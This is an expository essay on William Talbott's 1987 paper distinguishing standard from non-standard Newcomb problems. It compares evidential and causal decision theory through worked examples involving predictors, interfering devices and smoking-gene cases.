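# Talbott on Standard and Non-Standard Newcomb Problems

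## The ordinary predictor and the two theories of choice

Newcomb's problem is a puzzle in decision theory, the study of which option a person should choose given their beliefs and desires. The physicist William Newcomb thought of it in 1960, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969. It is interesting because two rules of choice that agree about nearly every ordinary decision recommend opposite acts here. The philosopher William J. Talbott published a paper on such problems, *Standard and Non-standard Newcomb Problems*, in the journal *Synthese* in 1987. In Nozick's version, the predictor forecasts the agent's choice but does not interfere with it.

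### Two boxes and a prediction

An agent stands before two boxes. One holds $1,000. The other is closed and holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. He may take the closed box alone (one-boxing) or take both (two-boxing), and all he cares about is how much money he ends up with. What the closed box holds depends on a predictor with an excellent record at foreseeing choices of this kind. If she foresaw that he would take the closed box alone, she put the million in it. If she foresaw that he would take both, she left it empty. Nozick (1991), in *Decisions of Principle, Principles of Decision*, gives the order of events: the predictor makes her forecast, then she fills the box or leaves it empty, and only after that does the agent choose. He knows all this, and she knows that he knows it. (In the 1969 version both boxes were closed. Schmidtz and Wright (2008), in *What Nozick Did for Decision Theory*,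 make the $1,000 visible because the story is easier to tell that way, and nothing in the structure changes.)

| | She foresaw one-boxing | She foresaw two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| Agent takes the closed box only | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Agent takes both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

One argument combines the table with the predictor's record. If the agent takes both boxes, she almost certainly foresaw it, and he will get $1,000. If he takes only the closed box, she almost certainly foresaw that, and he will get $1,000,000. So he should take one box.

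The dominance argument compares the two choices within each column of the same table. The million is already in the closed box or it isn't. If it is there, two-boxing pays $1,001,000 and one-boxing pays $1,000,000. If it isn't, two-boxing pays $1,000 and one-boxing pays nothing. Either way he is $1,000 better off with both boxes, so he should take both.

Dominance arguments sometimes fail. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* gives the example of a student who reasons that he will either pass his exam or fail it, that studying is wasted effort in either case, and that he had therefore better not study. His argument fails because studying raises his chance of passing. A dominance argument requires the columns of the decision table to be independent of the rows, and the textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* traces the whole dispute to which kind of independence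 is required. If the columns must be probabilistically independent of the acts, so that learning which act the agent performs doesn't change their probabilities, then the table above is as defective as the student's, because learning that the agent one-boxes makes it far more probable that the million is there. If the columns need only be causally independent, the table is fine, because nothing the agent does now can put money in the box or take it out.

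Redrawing the table doesn't help. Schmidtz and Wright consider one whose columns are "the predictor is right" and "the predictor is wrong". Neither act dominates, and since the first column is very probable, one-boxing looks obviously correct. But these columns fail the causal test, because the agent's act influences which column he is in. If the million is in the box, he makes the predictor right by taking one box and wrong by taking two. So anyone who already thinks that causal independence is what matters will reject the new table, just as anyone who thinks that probabilistic independence is what matters will reject the old one.

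### The two formulas

Evidential decision theory (EDT) holds that one should choose the act that would be the best news. Richard Jeffrey gave it its standard form in *The Logic of Decision* (1965). Where S₁, S₂ and so on are the possible states of the world, exactly one of which obtains, the evidential expected utility of an act A is

EEU(A) = P(S₁ | A) × U(A & S₁) + P(S₂ | A) × U(A & S₂) + …

P(S₁ | A) is the conditional probability of S₁ given A, or how probable the agent should think S₁ on learning that he does A. U(A & S₁) is how good it would be for him to do A in state S₁. So each possible outcome counts in proportion to its probability given the act.

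Take a predictor who is right 95% of the time, whichever way the agent chooses, and let utility be proportional to money. Then

EEU(one-boxing) = 0.95 × $1,000,000 + 0.05 × $0 = $950,000

EEU(two-boxing) = 0.05 × $1,001,000 + 0.95 × $1,000 = $51,000

EDT recommends one-boxing by a very wide margin. If the predictor is right with probability q, one-boxing has an expected value of $1,000,000q and two-boxing has an expected value of $1,001,000 − $1,000,000q. One-boxing is therefore ahead whenever q is above 0.5005, so the predictor only has to be slightly better than chance.

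"Right 95% of the time" is ambiguous, as Isaac Levi noticed in 1975 and Schmidtz and Wright report. The calculation needs the probability that she predicted one-boxing given that the agent one-boxes. A track record might instead give the probability that an agent one-boxes given that she predicted it, and the two can differ a lot. Suppose she predicted two-boxing for 1,980 people and one-boxing for 20, and was right about 95% of each group. Then 19 of the 20 took one box, but so did 99 of the 1,980, so only 19 of the 118 one-boxers, or about 16%, found a million. EDT would still favour one-boxing in this case, since hardly any two-boxers found a million either. From here on, the 95% is the probability of a correct prediction given the agent's act.

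Causal decision theory (CDT) holds that one should choose the act whose expected effects are best. Robert Stalnaker proposed the first formula for it in a letter of May 1972, later printed as Stalnaker (1980), in *Letter to David Lewis*. His idea was to replace the conditional probability with the probability of a conditional:

CEU(A) = P(A > S₁) × U(A & S₁) + P(A > S₂) × U(A & S₂) + …

Here "A > S₁" abbreviates "if the agent were to do A, S₁ would obtain". In most decisions the change makes no difference. In Newcomb's problem it makes all the difference, because the forecast came before the choice and would have been the same whatever the agent went on to do. So the probability that the million would be there if he took one box is just the probability that it is there, and the same goes for taking two. Call that probability p. Then

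CEU(one-boxing) = p × $1,000,000 + (1 − p) × $0 = $1,000,000p

CEU(two-boxing) = p × $1,001,000 + (1 − p) × $1,000 = $1,000,000p + $1,000

Two-boxing is ahead by $1,000 for every value of p. The predictor's accuracy doesn't affect this difference, though it still bears on what p should be. An agent who is sure that he will take both boxes should set p at 0.05. He then values two-boxing at $51,000, as EDT does, but he values one-boxing at $50,000, whereas EDT values it at $950,000. An agent who is sure that he will take one box should set p at 0.95, and according to CDT he is choosing an expected $950,000 over an expected $951,000. The two theories agree about what the act indicates. As Stalnaker remarked, someone who has just taken both boxes would be rational to bet that the million is not there. He would be wrong, though, to think that he could have put it there by choosing differently.

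There are other versions of CDT. David Lewis's, for instance, uses no conditionals and instead averages over hypotheses about how the things the agent cares about depend causally on what he does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that these versions agree about Newcomb's problem, so any of them will do here.

### The case for each answer

One-boxers argue from average winnings. With a predictor that is right 95% of the time, people who take one box average $950,000 and people who take both average $51,000. The agent wants only money, can see which group gets more of it, and is free to join that group.

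Lewis gave the two-boxers' reply in *Why Aincha Rich* (1981), whose title comes from the one-boxers' taunt that if two-boxers are so smart, they should be rich. Lewis answered that when two-boxers made their choice "there were no millions to be had", because the predictor had reserved the riches for people who would choose irrationally. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* draws a comparison with air travel. People who fly business class are on average richer than people who fly economy, but it doesn't follow that a poor man could get rich by flying business class. In effect, the one-boxer with a million chose $1,000,000 over $1,001,000, while the two-boxer with a thousand chose $1,000 over nothing.

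The reply shows that comparing averages is different from comparing what any one agent could have got from the boxes in front of him. It doesn't show that it is bad to be a one-boxer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a causal theorist who grants that a person expecting to meet the predictor should cultivate a disposition to one-box, since the disposition would lead the predictor to fill the box. The theorist still holds that one-boxing is a mistake once the predictor has made her forecast.

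Two-boxers also have an argument about advice. Suppose that a friend of the agent helped to pack the boxes and will signal which choice would pay him more. She will signal "both" whether the closed box is empty or contains the million, so he can follow her advice without seeing the signal, or even without having such a friend. Ignorance often excuses people from doing what is best in light of all the facts, but usually because they don't know which act that is, and here the agent does know. Under EDT, he should even pay to stay ignorant. If he saw inside the closed box, he would take both boxes whatever he saw. EDT puts the expected payoff of an agent who will take both at $51,000, so it recommends paying $100,000 to keep the lid shut and taking one box.

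Philosophers still disagree about the problem. In a 2020 survey of professional philosophers, reported in the encyclopedia article *Newcomb's problem*, 39.0% chose two boxes and 31.2% chose one. Nozick suspected that even people with firm views are less sure than they sound, and proposed varying the visible sum. He guessed that few people would take both boxes for an extra cent, though the dominance argument works just as well for one cent as for $1,000. He also guessed that few would be comfortable leaving $900,000 behind, though with a predictor who is right 99% of the time, the expected-utility argument implies that the agent should leave any visible sum below $980,000. Nozick concluded that both rules have legitimate force, and suggested ranking acts by a weighted sum of CEU and EEU.

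### Barometers, storms and the appeal to common causes

Critics of EDT wanted a case in which intuitions did not split, and they found it in correlations produced by a common cause, an earlier factor that influences both of two correlated things. When the needle of a barometer drops, a storm often follows, because a fall in air pressure causes both. Nobody would hold the needle up to prevent a storm. Suppose that storms follow 80% of falls in pressure and only 10% of other days. Someone who knows only that the needle has dropped should expect a storm. But someone who already knows from another instrument that the pressure has fallen puts the chance of a storm at 80%, whether the needle has dropped or stuck. The pressure screens off the needle from the storm, which means that once the pressure is known, the needle's position provides no further evidence about the storm.

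By the early 1980s, cases of this shape were central to the argument against EDT. In them the agent's own act takes the place of the needle, as when a gene both inclines people to smoke and gives them cancer. Giving up a harmless pleasure because it is a bad sign looks like holding up the needle, and most people find the causal answer obvious. EDT seems to recommend giving it up, though its defenders replied with the "tickle defence", that an agent who knows his own desires gets no further evidence from his act. Stalnaker had already used a smoking example to support the causal formula in 1972. In *Causal decision theory* (1988, first published in 1981), Lewis charged the noncausal theory with "an irrational policy of managing the news", while admitting that many philosophers who understood the issues well disagreed about Newcomb problems. A dissertation of the time, *Rational Decision Theory*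 (1983), lists Newcomb's problem and the smoking gene together as "causal counterexamples" to theories like Jeffrey's. Treating the two as instances of one problem is attractive because the near-agreement about the gene would then carry over to the boxes, and EDT would be wrong about both.

The gene case and the ordinary predictor case look alike. In one common telling, the predictor scans the agent's brain the night before, so his brain state leads to both her forecast and his choice, much as the gene leads to both the cancer and the smoking. The act doesn't cause the thing it indicates in either case. But the predictor forecasts the decision the agent will reach by weighing up the boxes, and she fills the box accordingly. A gene involves no forecast, and it may push a person towards an act whatever his reasoning supports. These differences raise the question of whether the two cases have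 the same structure.

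## The predictor who interferes with the decision

### Talbott's three claims

In *Standard and non-standard Newcomb problems*, Talbott (1987) held that the gene case differs in structure from the ordinary predictor case and corresponds instead to one in which the predictor makes her own forecasts come true. Talbott had completed his doctorate at Harvard in 1976, with Nozick as one of his two advisers. A reader could accept the first of the three claims in the paper's abstract and reject the other two.

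Talbott distinguishes standard from non-standard Newcomb problems. In a standard problem, the predictor genuinely predicts the agent's decision. In a non-standard one, she "guarantees the truth of her 'predictions' by interfering with the agent's decision", so that he chooses as she "predicted" he would. Talbott's quotation marks around "predictions" seem right, because someone who calls heads and then turns the coin heads up has not foreseen the result.

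Talbott's second claim is that examples involving common causes, especially genetically influenced choices, are "analytically equivalent" to non-standard problems, not standard ones. He does not define the phrase in the abstract. Presumably he means that the cases share whatever structure matters to a theory of choice, so a theory must treat them alike.

The third claim is that causal and epistemic decision theories, "when properly qualified", diverge only on standard problems ("epistemic decision theory" is Talbott's name for EDT). Given the second claim, they don't diverge on the gene. If that is right, EDT would also give the popular answer about the gene, so its critics would lose their best example and the boxes would have to be argued about separately. This doesn't settle whether one should take one box or two in the standard problem, and Talbott doesn't answer that question in the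 paper's abstract.

### A coin and a device

A reconstruction shows how an interfering predictor could produce the same track record as a genuine one. Its device and figures are illustrative and do not come from Talbott's abstract.

Before the agent arrives, the predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, she writes down "one box" and puts the million in the closed box. If it lands tails, she writes down "both boxes" and leaves the closed box empty. She then switches on a device that acts on the agent's brain. With probability 0.9, the device makes him choose what she wrote down. Otherwise it stays idle, and he chooses the option his own reasoning supports. That option is his own verdict, which may differ from the choice he ends up making.

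Suppose that 1,000 people go through this, and that their own verdicts split evenly between one box and two.

| | Million in the box | Box empty |
|---|---|---|
| Device forces the choice | 450 take one box | 450 take both |
| Device idle, own verdict is one box | 25 take one box | 25 take one box |
| Device idle, own verdict is both boxes | 25 take both | 25 take both |

Of the 500 people who take one box, 475 find the million, and of the 500 who take both, 475 find the closed box empty. The "predictions" therefore match the choices 95% of the time in both groups. The same is true of the ordinary predictor who is right 95% of the time, so an observer who saw only choices and payouts could not tell the two predictors apart.

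(The overall match rate doesn't depend on the even split. The device secures a match in 90% of all cases, and in the other 10% the coin agrees with the agent's verdict half the time, whatever that verdict is. But the rates for each choice do depend on it. If everyone's own verdict were to take both boxes, the only people to take one box would be those whom the device had forced, and every one of them would find a million.)

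Applied to the choice made, EDT gives the same values as before, $950,000 for taking one box and $51,000 for taking both, because the conditional probabilities are the same. CDT gives $500,000 for taking one box and $501,000 for taking both, because the coin has already landed and the million is there with probability 0.5 whatever the agent does. The theories therefore disagree, as they do with the ordinary predictor.

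The result changes if we evaluate the agent's own verdict. Suppose his verdict is to take one box. Half the time the million is there, and he gets it whether or not the device acts. The other half, the box is empty, and the device makes him take both boxes with probability 0.9, so he gets $1,000. Otherwise he takes only the empty box and gets nothing.

EEU(verdict: one box) = 0.5 × $1,000,000 + 0.5 × (0.9 × $1,000 + 0.1 × $0) = $500,450

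If he concludes that he should take both boxes, the device usually stops him from taking the extra $1,000 when the million is there, and leaves his choice unchanged when it isn't.

EEU(verdict: both) = 0.5 × (0.9 × $1,000,000 + 0.1 × $1,001,000) + 0.5 × $1,000 = $500,550

CDT gives the same two figures, since the verdict neither affects the coin nor provides evidence about it. Under both theories, the verdict to take both boxes is worth $100 more in expectation, which is the visible $1,000 multiplied by the 10% chance that the device stays idle and the verdict takes effect.

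| What the theory evaluates | EDT, one box | EDT, both | CDT, one box | CDT, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choice made | $950,000 | $51,000 | $500,000 | $501,000 |
| Own verdict | $500,450 | $500,550 | $500,450 | $500,550 |

Talbott's predictor *guarantees* her predictions, so strictly his case is the one in which the device always acts. Each verdict is then worth $500,500, and the theories still agree, but only in the sense that neither favors one verdict over the other. The 90% device is a more useful test because the agent's reasoning can still affect the outcome.

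### Where the evidence goes

The coin influences both the contents of the box and, through the device, the choice, so the choice is good evidence about the box. The agent's verdict also influences the choice when the device is idle, but the verdict and the coin don't influence each other. If we sort the 1,000 people by verdict instead of by choice, 250 of the 500 whose verdict was one box have a full box, and so do 250 of the 500 whose verdict was both. Almost all the apparent success of one-boxers comes from the 450 people whom the device steered to a full box, and no one can join that group by reasoning to one-boxing.

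With a genuine predictor, there is no interference to remove. She forecasts which choice the agent's reasoning will support, and he then makes that choice. Sorting people by verdict therefore gives the same groups as sorting them by choice, and 95% of those whose verdict is to take one box still find the million. EDT values the one-box verdict at $950,000 and the two-box verdict at $51,000, while CDT still values the two-box verdict $1,000 higher than the one-box verdict. This is the pattern in Talbott's third claim, and the reconstruction produces it by applying both theories to the agent's own verdict throughout.

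But the agreement between the theories depends on the coin as much as on the device. Suppose that the predictor instead decides what to write down by making a rough forecast of the agent's verdict, correct 60% of the time, and then uses the same device to improve her record. EDT now values the verdict to take one box at $600,360 and the verdict to take both at $400,640, while CDT still prefers the second by $100. The theories therefore diverge again despite the interference. With these payoffs, EDT switches to one-boxing as soon as the forecast is right more than about 50.005% of the time. Such a predictor both predicts and interferes, so she falls between Talbott's two kinds. The theories agree in the coin case because the verdict is independent of the contents of the box, and interference has that result only if the "prediction" doesn't also track the agent's reasoning.

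### What the agent has to know

The agent must therefore know, or at least believe, that nobody consulted his reasoning when filling the box. He doesn't need to know what proportion of other people reach each verdict. He also doesn't need to know how often the device acts, because two-boxing is the better verdict as long as there is some chance that the verdict will stand.

He also has to be able to tell which conclusion is his own. In the version above, the device acts after he has finished reasoning, so he can reach one verdict and then do something else. Talbott's wording also allows for a predictor who interferes with the reasoning itself, for instance by planting a conclusion along with a feeling of having been persuaded by the arguments. If the agent can't distinguish a planted conclusion from one he reached himself, then finding himself convinced that he should take one box is strong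 evidence that the million is there (95%, on the earlier numbers). If he then evaluates the conclusions he seems to reach, one-boxing is again worth $950,000 and two-boxing $51,000. To get the answer that favors two-boxing, he has to set aside the cases in which the device acts and ask what his reasoning should support when the device is idle. In those cases the million is there half the time, so two-boxing is worth $501,000 and one-boxing $500,000.

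Knowing his own verdict does not help him if he goes on evaluating choices. Suppose he knows he has concluded that he should take both boxes. If he then takes only one, the device must have acted, and the million is certainly there. If he takes both, the chance of a million is only 1 in 11. Applied to the choice, EDT now gives expected values of $1,000,000 for one box and about $91,909 for both, a slightly wider gap than before he knew his verdict.

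This is a problem for the tickle defence. Huttegger's *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* (2023) explains that the philosopher Ellery Eells assumed that a common cause makes a rational person act by giving him beliefs and desires that make the act look best. The device violates that assumption because it produces the choice without going through his beliefs and desires.

### What "properly qualified" could mean

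The abstract implies that the missing qualification must remove the disagreement over interference but leave the disagreement over genuine prediction in place.

Full self-knowledge doesn't help with the device, and it may also remove the disagreement over the ordinary predictor. If the predictor worked from the agent's beliefs and desires, and he knows them as well as she does, he learns nothing more about her forecast from his verdict. Huttegger reaches roughly this position. He argues that EDT and CDT agree about Newcomb's problem when the agent acts with "integrity", meaning that his choice rests only on his beliefs, his desires and a decision rule he endorses. They can conflict only when he thinks hidden factors influence his choice. This is nearly the reverse of Talbott's classification. The two accounts differ over what the theories are supposed to evaluate. Huttegger has EDT evaluate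 the act and asks what the agent can learn about himself beforehand, so interference causes the conflict. If the theories evaluate the agent's own verdict instead, interference doesn't matter, and only a forecast of the verdict can cause a conflict.

The bibliography of *Standard and non-standard newcomb problems* (1987) includes another candidate, Huw Price's article *Against Causal Decision Theory* (1986). Price argued that in medical Newcomb problems a free agent cannot treat the act he is considering as evidence about its causes. This would protect EDT where Talbott wanted to protect it, but the argument is difficult to limit to those cases. Frank Ramsey, whom Huttegger quotes, thought that a person's present volition is irrelevant, for that person, to *any* past event. The ordinary predictor's forecast is a past event, so if Ramsey was right, the theories agree about her case as well,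 and Talbott's third claim is false.

A third possibility is to say that decision theory doesn't apply to people whose choices someone else controls. Eells and Sober (1986), in *Common Causes and Decision Theory*, defended EDT by appeal to assumptions about rational deliberation. In a passage that Armendt (1988) quotes in *Impartiality and Causal Decision Theory*, they discuss a case very similar to Talbott's interfering predictor. They argue that if an agent believes something will make his act fit the correlation however his deliberation turns out, he should not think standards of rational decision appropriate to his problem. Where such a factor operates only some of the time, they add, EDT does worse than CDT only to the extent that the problem is unsuitable for those standards.

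Armendt accepts the point about complete control but not the extension to partial control. He thinks a theory of rational choice should get the answer right if the agent's deliberation can still make a difference. He imagines someone who believes that space aliens influence his choices in a random 1% of his problems, and that he can't detect beforehand when they will. It would be absurd to tell this person that decision theory doesn't apply to the other 99%.

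The coin and the device support Armendt here. If the device acts only 1% of the time and verdicts are still evenly split, EDT applied to choices gives $505,000 for one box and $496,000 for both. It still recommends one-boxing, as it does whenever the device acts more than once in every thousand decisions. The expected cost of following this advice has gone up, although Eells and Sober could point out that the gap between EDT's two figures has shrunk from $899,000 to $9,000. A verdict to take one box costs the agent $100 when the device acts 90% of the time and $990 when it acts 1% of the time, because his verdict then nearly always takes effect. The bad advice therefore does the most harm when the verdict is most likely to take effect, which is also when decision theory is most clearly appropriate.

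That leaves evaluating verdicts, which does satisfy the constraint. It is unclear whether Talbott had this in mind. It matters more whether this would count as EDT, since a critic could object that a defender who evaluates verdicts instead of choices whenever evaluating choices gives an embarrassing answer has changed the theory.

Richard Jeffrey's account of options offers a good reply to the critic. Skyrms (1990), in *Ratifiability and the Logic of Decision*, notes that the acts in Jeffrey's theory are propositions "within the agent's power to make true if he pleases". When the 90% device is running, the agent does not have that power over taking both boxes. He will end up taking both with probability 0.45 if his verdict is one box and 0.55 if his verdict is both, so his deliberation can move the chance by only ten percentage points. Jeffrey, in *Chapter 4: Decision*, similarly wrote that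 quitting and continuing "are not options" for a smoker whose genes fix the odds of his quitting, whereas someone facing the ordinary boxes can surely reach out and take one or both. By that standard, an evidential theorist who evaluates verdicts is applying the theory to the right options.

The critic can answer that drawing up the list takes causal knowledge, which EDT was meant to do without. Skyrms agrees that identifying the relevant acts requires causal judgment. But he says this about every application of Jeffrey's theory, including uncontroversial ones, so the need for causal judgment can't by itself show that evaluating verdicts is a revision.

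Separating decisions from performances isn't enough, though. Jeffrey proposed that an agent should choose only *ratifiable* options, those that look at least as good as any alternative on the supposition that he will finally choose them. Sobel (1986), in *Metatickles and Ratificationism*, classed this as a revision of EDT because it replaces the rule of maximizing expected utility with the rule of making ratifiable decisions. The new rule also treats decisions as distinct from acts and prior to them. But ratifiability still compares performances, and it can give the opposite answer to a comparison of decisions. If the device acts after the agent's final decision, one-boxing looks better whether we suppose that he has decided on both boxes ($1,000,000 against $91,909) or on one box (about $909,091 against $1,000). So only one-boxing is ratifiable, even though the decision to one-box is worth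 $100 less than the decision to take both.

The claim that evaluating verdicts merely applies EDT is most plausible when the device acts after the agent has finished reasoning. He can then make a verdict true by reasoning to it, and EDT needs no new rule to rank the verdicts. The claim is much less plausible when the device plants conclusions. The agent cannot tell whether the conclusion he seems to have reached is his own, and he considers only the cases in which the device is idle because his reasoning has no effect in the others. That reason is causal and goes beyond picking out what he can make true, so an evidential theorist who relies on it has borrowed a good deal from CDT.

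## The gene that influences choices

### The smoker and the scholar

Suppose a woman believes that smoking is harmless, but that smokers get lung cancer more often than other people because a gene causes both. It inclines its carriers to smoke and, by a separate mechanism, gives them cancer. She would slightly prefer to smoke, and she would very much prefer not to have cancer. (Smoking really does cause lung cancer. The statistician R. A. Fisher defended the genetic hypothesis in the 1950s, and decision theorists have kept it as an example.)

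Under CDT she should smoke, and under EDT it seems she should abstain. *Realistic Newcomb Problems (EDC, ch.4)*, a blog post about a book by the philosopher Arif Ahmed, notes that almost everyone thinks EDT's answer is wrong.

Suppose that cancer is worth −100 and smoking +1, and that all carriers of the gene get cancer and nobody else does. If half of people carry the gene, the expected value under CDT is −49 for smoking and −50 for abstaining. Under EDT, the expected values depend on how strongly smoking indicates the gene.

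Nozick had used a case with the same structure in 1969. A man doesn't know which of two men is his father. One of them died of a terrible inherited disease and also had a heritable tendency to choose an intellectual life. The other had neither. The son is deciding between an academic career, which he mildly prefers, and professional sport. Choosing the academic career would be evidence that he has inherited the disease. Nozick thought it would be absurd to take up sport for this reason, and concluded that Jeffrey's rule fails when acts indicate a state of the world without influencing it.

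In a note, though, Nozick admitted that the example was not fully satisfactory. Preferring the academic life should be as strong a sign of the tendency as choosing it. So if the son prefers it but picks sport because of an expected-utility calculation, his choice gives him no reassurance. To avoid this, the example needs a tendency to *decide* a certain way. This tendency must be undetectable from the person's preferences, yet probably absent in someone who decides the other way on expected-utility grounds. Nozick wasn't sure that anyone could work out the details coherently.

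### From the gene to the interfering predictor

Talbott's second claim is that such cases correspond to the one in which the predictor interferes. Here is one way to match them, using the coin and the device from the reconstruction above.

| Interfering predictor | Smoking case |
|---|---|
| The predictor, whose coin settles what she writes down | The gene, which inheritance gives to some people and not others |
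| The closed box is empty | The woman gets cancer |
| The closed box holds the million | She stays healthy |
| The visible $1,000 | The pleasure of smoking |
| Taking both boxes | Smoking |
| Taking only the closed box | Abstaining |
| The device that acts on the agent's brain | The gene's influence on whether she smokes |

Nobody in the right-hand column forecasts anything, which supports the comparison. But the match is imperfect, because Talbott's predictor guarantees that her "predictions" come true, whereas a gene that merely influences choices doesn't guarantee what anyone will choose. The device also pushes people in both directions, while a gene for smoking might push carriers towards smoking and have no effect on anyone else.

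The table leaves out a condition that matters more than these differences. With the coin and the device, EDT and CDT agreed about the agent's own verdict because the verdict was independent of what was in the box. For the gene case to be "analytically equivalent", the gene would therefore have to be equally common among people whose own reasoning supports smoking and people whose reasoning supports abstaining. Its correlation with smoking would have to come from something other than their verdicts. Knowing that the gene influences choices isn't enough to tell whether it meets this condition.

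### A gene that overrides reasoning

Suppose first that the gene bypasses the woman's reasoning. It makes 80% of carriers smoke, regardless of what they conclude. The remaining carriers and all non-carriers act on their own reasoning, which favors smoking for half the people in each group. Out of 1,000 people, 700 smoke, and 450 of these carry the gene (64%). Of the 300 who abstain, only 50 carry it (17%). EDT applied to the act therefore values smoking at about −63 and abstaining at about −17.

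Half of the people who reach each verdict carry the gene. Under both EDT and CDT, a verdict to smoke is worth −49. A verdict to abstain is worth −49.6, because there is a 40% chance that she carries the gene and it makes her smoke anyway. So the comparison with the interfering predictor holds even if the gene pushes in only one direction and sometimes fails.

Bas van Fraassen suggested a similar case, in which the gene affects whether an intention to smoke leads to smoking. According to *Realistic Newcomb Problems (EDC, ch.4)*, Ahmed replied that the agent's real options are then something like trying to smoke and not smoking. Trying isn't evidence of the gene even if smoking is, so under EDT she should try. This is very close to evaluating her own verdict, and it supports Talbott's classification of this kind of gene.

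### A gene that works through a craving

A more natural story is that the gene makes people want to smoke. Suppose that half of people carry it, that 90% of carriers and 10% of others have a craving, and that 90% of people with the craving smoke, as do 10% of people without it. Whether someone smokes depends on the gene only through the craving. For 1,000 people this gives:

| | Carriers who smoke | Carriers who abstain | Others who smoke | Others who abstain |
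|---|---|---|---|---|
| Craving | 405 | 45 | 45 | 5 |
| No craving | 5 | 45 | 45 | 405 |

Of the 500 smokers, 410 are carriers, so learning only that someone smokes raises the probability of the gene from 50% to 82%, while learning only that someone abstains lowers it to 18%. A woman who uses these figures and knows nothing about her own cravings gets −81 for smoking and −18 for abstaining, so according to EDT she should abstain.

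But she can presumably tell whether she has a craving. If she does, the relevant people are those in the top row. Of the 450 who smoke, 405 carry the gene, and of the 50 who abstain, 45 do, so her probability of having the gene is 90% whether or not she smokes. Smoking is now worth −89 and abstaining −90, so EDT recommends smoking. If she has no craving, the probability is 10% whether or not she smokes, and smoking is still better, at −9 against −10. The craving screens off the act from the gene. Once she knows whether she has a craving, her choice gives her no further evidence about the gene.

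This is the tickle defence, with the craving as the "tickle". It gives Talbott the agreement he wanted, but not the equivalence. Self-knowledge is all the woman with the craving needs, but it didn't help an agent who faced the device and applied EDT to his act. The craving is also one of the desires she reasons from, so it can change which verdict her reasoning supports, whereas the device only changed what happened to the verdict afterwards.

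Talbott could describe the craving as an alien influence that interferes with a smoker's decision. That seems right for an addict who wishes she didn't want to smoke. It is less convincing for someone who enjoys smoking more than other people do, because the extra enjoyment gives her a reason to smoke.

### A gene that shapes the reasoning itself

The hardest case for Talbott is a gene that works through the agent's reasoning. In his 1969 paper, Nozick imagined a gene that disposes people to choose dominant actions. Suppose such a gene also causes cancer. It leads 90% of its carriers to accept the dominance argument for smoking, while only 10% of non-carriers accept the argument. Half of people carry the gene, and everyone does what they conclude they should do.

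Everyone's verdict matches their act, so evaluating verdicts instead of acts changes nothing. Of those who conclude that they should smoke, 90% have the gene, compared with 10% of those who conclude that they should abstain. EDT values the verdict to smoke at −89 and the verdict to abstain at −10, while CDT still prefers smoking by 1. This is the pattern of the *standard* problem, in which the agent's reasoning is evidence about something it doesn't affect.

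Self-knowledge may still help here, but Talbott can't appeal to it without giving up his third claim. If the woman already knows that she finds the dominance argument convincing, she should put the probability that she has the gene at 90% before she lights a cigarette, and smoking won't raise it. Self-knowledge can remove the disagreement over the ordinary predictor in the same way.

Talbott might reply that a verdict produced by a gene isn't the agent's own, and that the woman should consider what her reasoning would support without the gene's influence. I doubt this can save the general claim about common causes, since all reasoning has earlier causes, and the predictor who scans a brain the night before relies on them. If a genetic cause were enough to stop a verdict from being the agent's own, it would be hard to explain why upbringing or last night's brain state wouldn't do the same,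 and there might be no standard problems left.

In another version of this kind of case, "Smoking Lesion 2" from *Realistic Newcomb Problems (EDC, ch.4)*, carriers of the gene reason impeccably. The gene gives them such an overwhelming desire to smoke that they prefer smoking with cancer to abstaining without it, so it is rational for them to smoke, and all of them do. The agent lacks the gene. She mildly prefers smoking and strongly prefers to avoid cancer, but she doesn't know how strong her own desires are. If she abstained, she could be almost certain that she lacks the gene, so she should abstain according to EDT but smoke according to CDT. The post is tentative about whether the case is coherent. If it is, a common cause can make EDT and CDT disagree without overriding anyone's reasoning.

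Talbott could give up these cases and keep the rest, but his abstract makes the claim about "examples involving common causes" without restriction.

### A predictor who reads the gene

Suppose that a predictor tests the agent's DNA instead of looking at his brain. If she finds a gene that makes people take one box, she puts the million in the closed box. She genuinely predicts his choice and does not interfere with it, so by Talbott's description this is a standard problem. But the gene is a common cause of his choice and of the million being in the box, so by Talbott's second claim the problem should be non-standard.

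The answer depends on how the gene works. Suppose it replaces both the coin and the device, so that with probability 0.9 it forces carriers to take one box and non-carriers to take both, whatever they conclude. Then the earlier figures still apply, and both theories rate a verdict to take both boxes $100 higher than a verdict to take one. The predictor has forecast the act but not the verdict. If the gene instead makes arguments for one-boxing seem convincing, her DNA test lets her forecast the verdict, and the theories disagree. Whether they disagree depends on whether the contents of the box are correlated with the agent's own reasoning, regardless of who or what produces the correlation.

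Nozick pointed out a different contrast. In Newcomb's problem, the explanation of why the million is there refers to the agent's action, because it includes what the predictor believed he would do. An explanation of why someone has a genetic disease refers to no action. This difference is real, but it can't account for when EDT and CDT disagree. Both theories use only the agent's probabilities and causal powers, and these would stay the same if a machine replaced the predictor, detecting the gene and dropping money into a box without any beliefs about anyone's choice.

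An agent who cultivates a disposition to one-box can change the result of next year's brain scan, but not of a DNA test. This gives some support to treating genes and ordinary predictors separately, even when the gene shapes reasoning. But the difference concerns what he should do before the prediction, and it is gone by the time he faces the boxes.

### Eells, Sober and Price

Others had argued before Talbott that EDT gives the right answer in the gene case. The tickle defence was circulating by 1980. Price (2011), in *Causation, Chance and the Rational Significance of Supernatural Evidence*, quotes Skyrms as saying he heard it independently from Frank Jackson, Jeffrey, Lewis and Isaac Levi. Ellery Eells developed it most fully in *Rational Decision and Causality* (1982).

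Eells assumed that a common cause works through a rational person's beliefs and desires, and that she believes this about herself. The "tickle" could therefore be a fact about those beliefs and desires, which Huttegger calls a "metatickle", rather than a literal craving. Once she knows her beliefs and desires, her act gives her no further evidence about whether she has the gene. Her act is also no evidence about cancer, given the presence or absence of the gene. Together these imply that smoking is no evidence of cancer for her, so EDT agrees with CDT.

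The second step assumes that the gene forms a *conjunctive fork* with its effects, meaning that smoking and cancer are correlated in the population as a whole but independent among carriers and among non-carriers. Not every common cause forms such a fork. A gene might, for example, be dormant in half of its carriers, causing both a craving to smoke and cancer where it is active and neither where it is dormant. Among known carriers, smoking would then still be a sign of cancer, because it would be a sign that the gene is active.

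Eells and Sober defended EDT without the conjunctive-fork assumption. According to Armendt, one key idea of their defence is that a rational agent's choices depend only on his beliefs, desires and deliberation, and that he knows this. This might be enough for the case of the dormant gene. If the gene's activity can affect the woman's choice only through a craving she knows about, smoking gives her no further evidence about whether it is active, even if she doesn't know whether she carries the gene.

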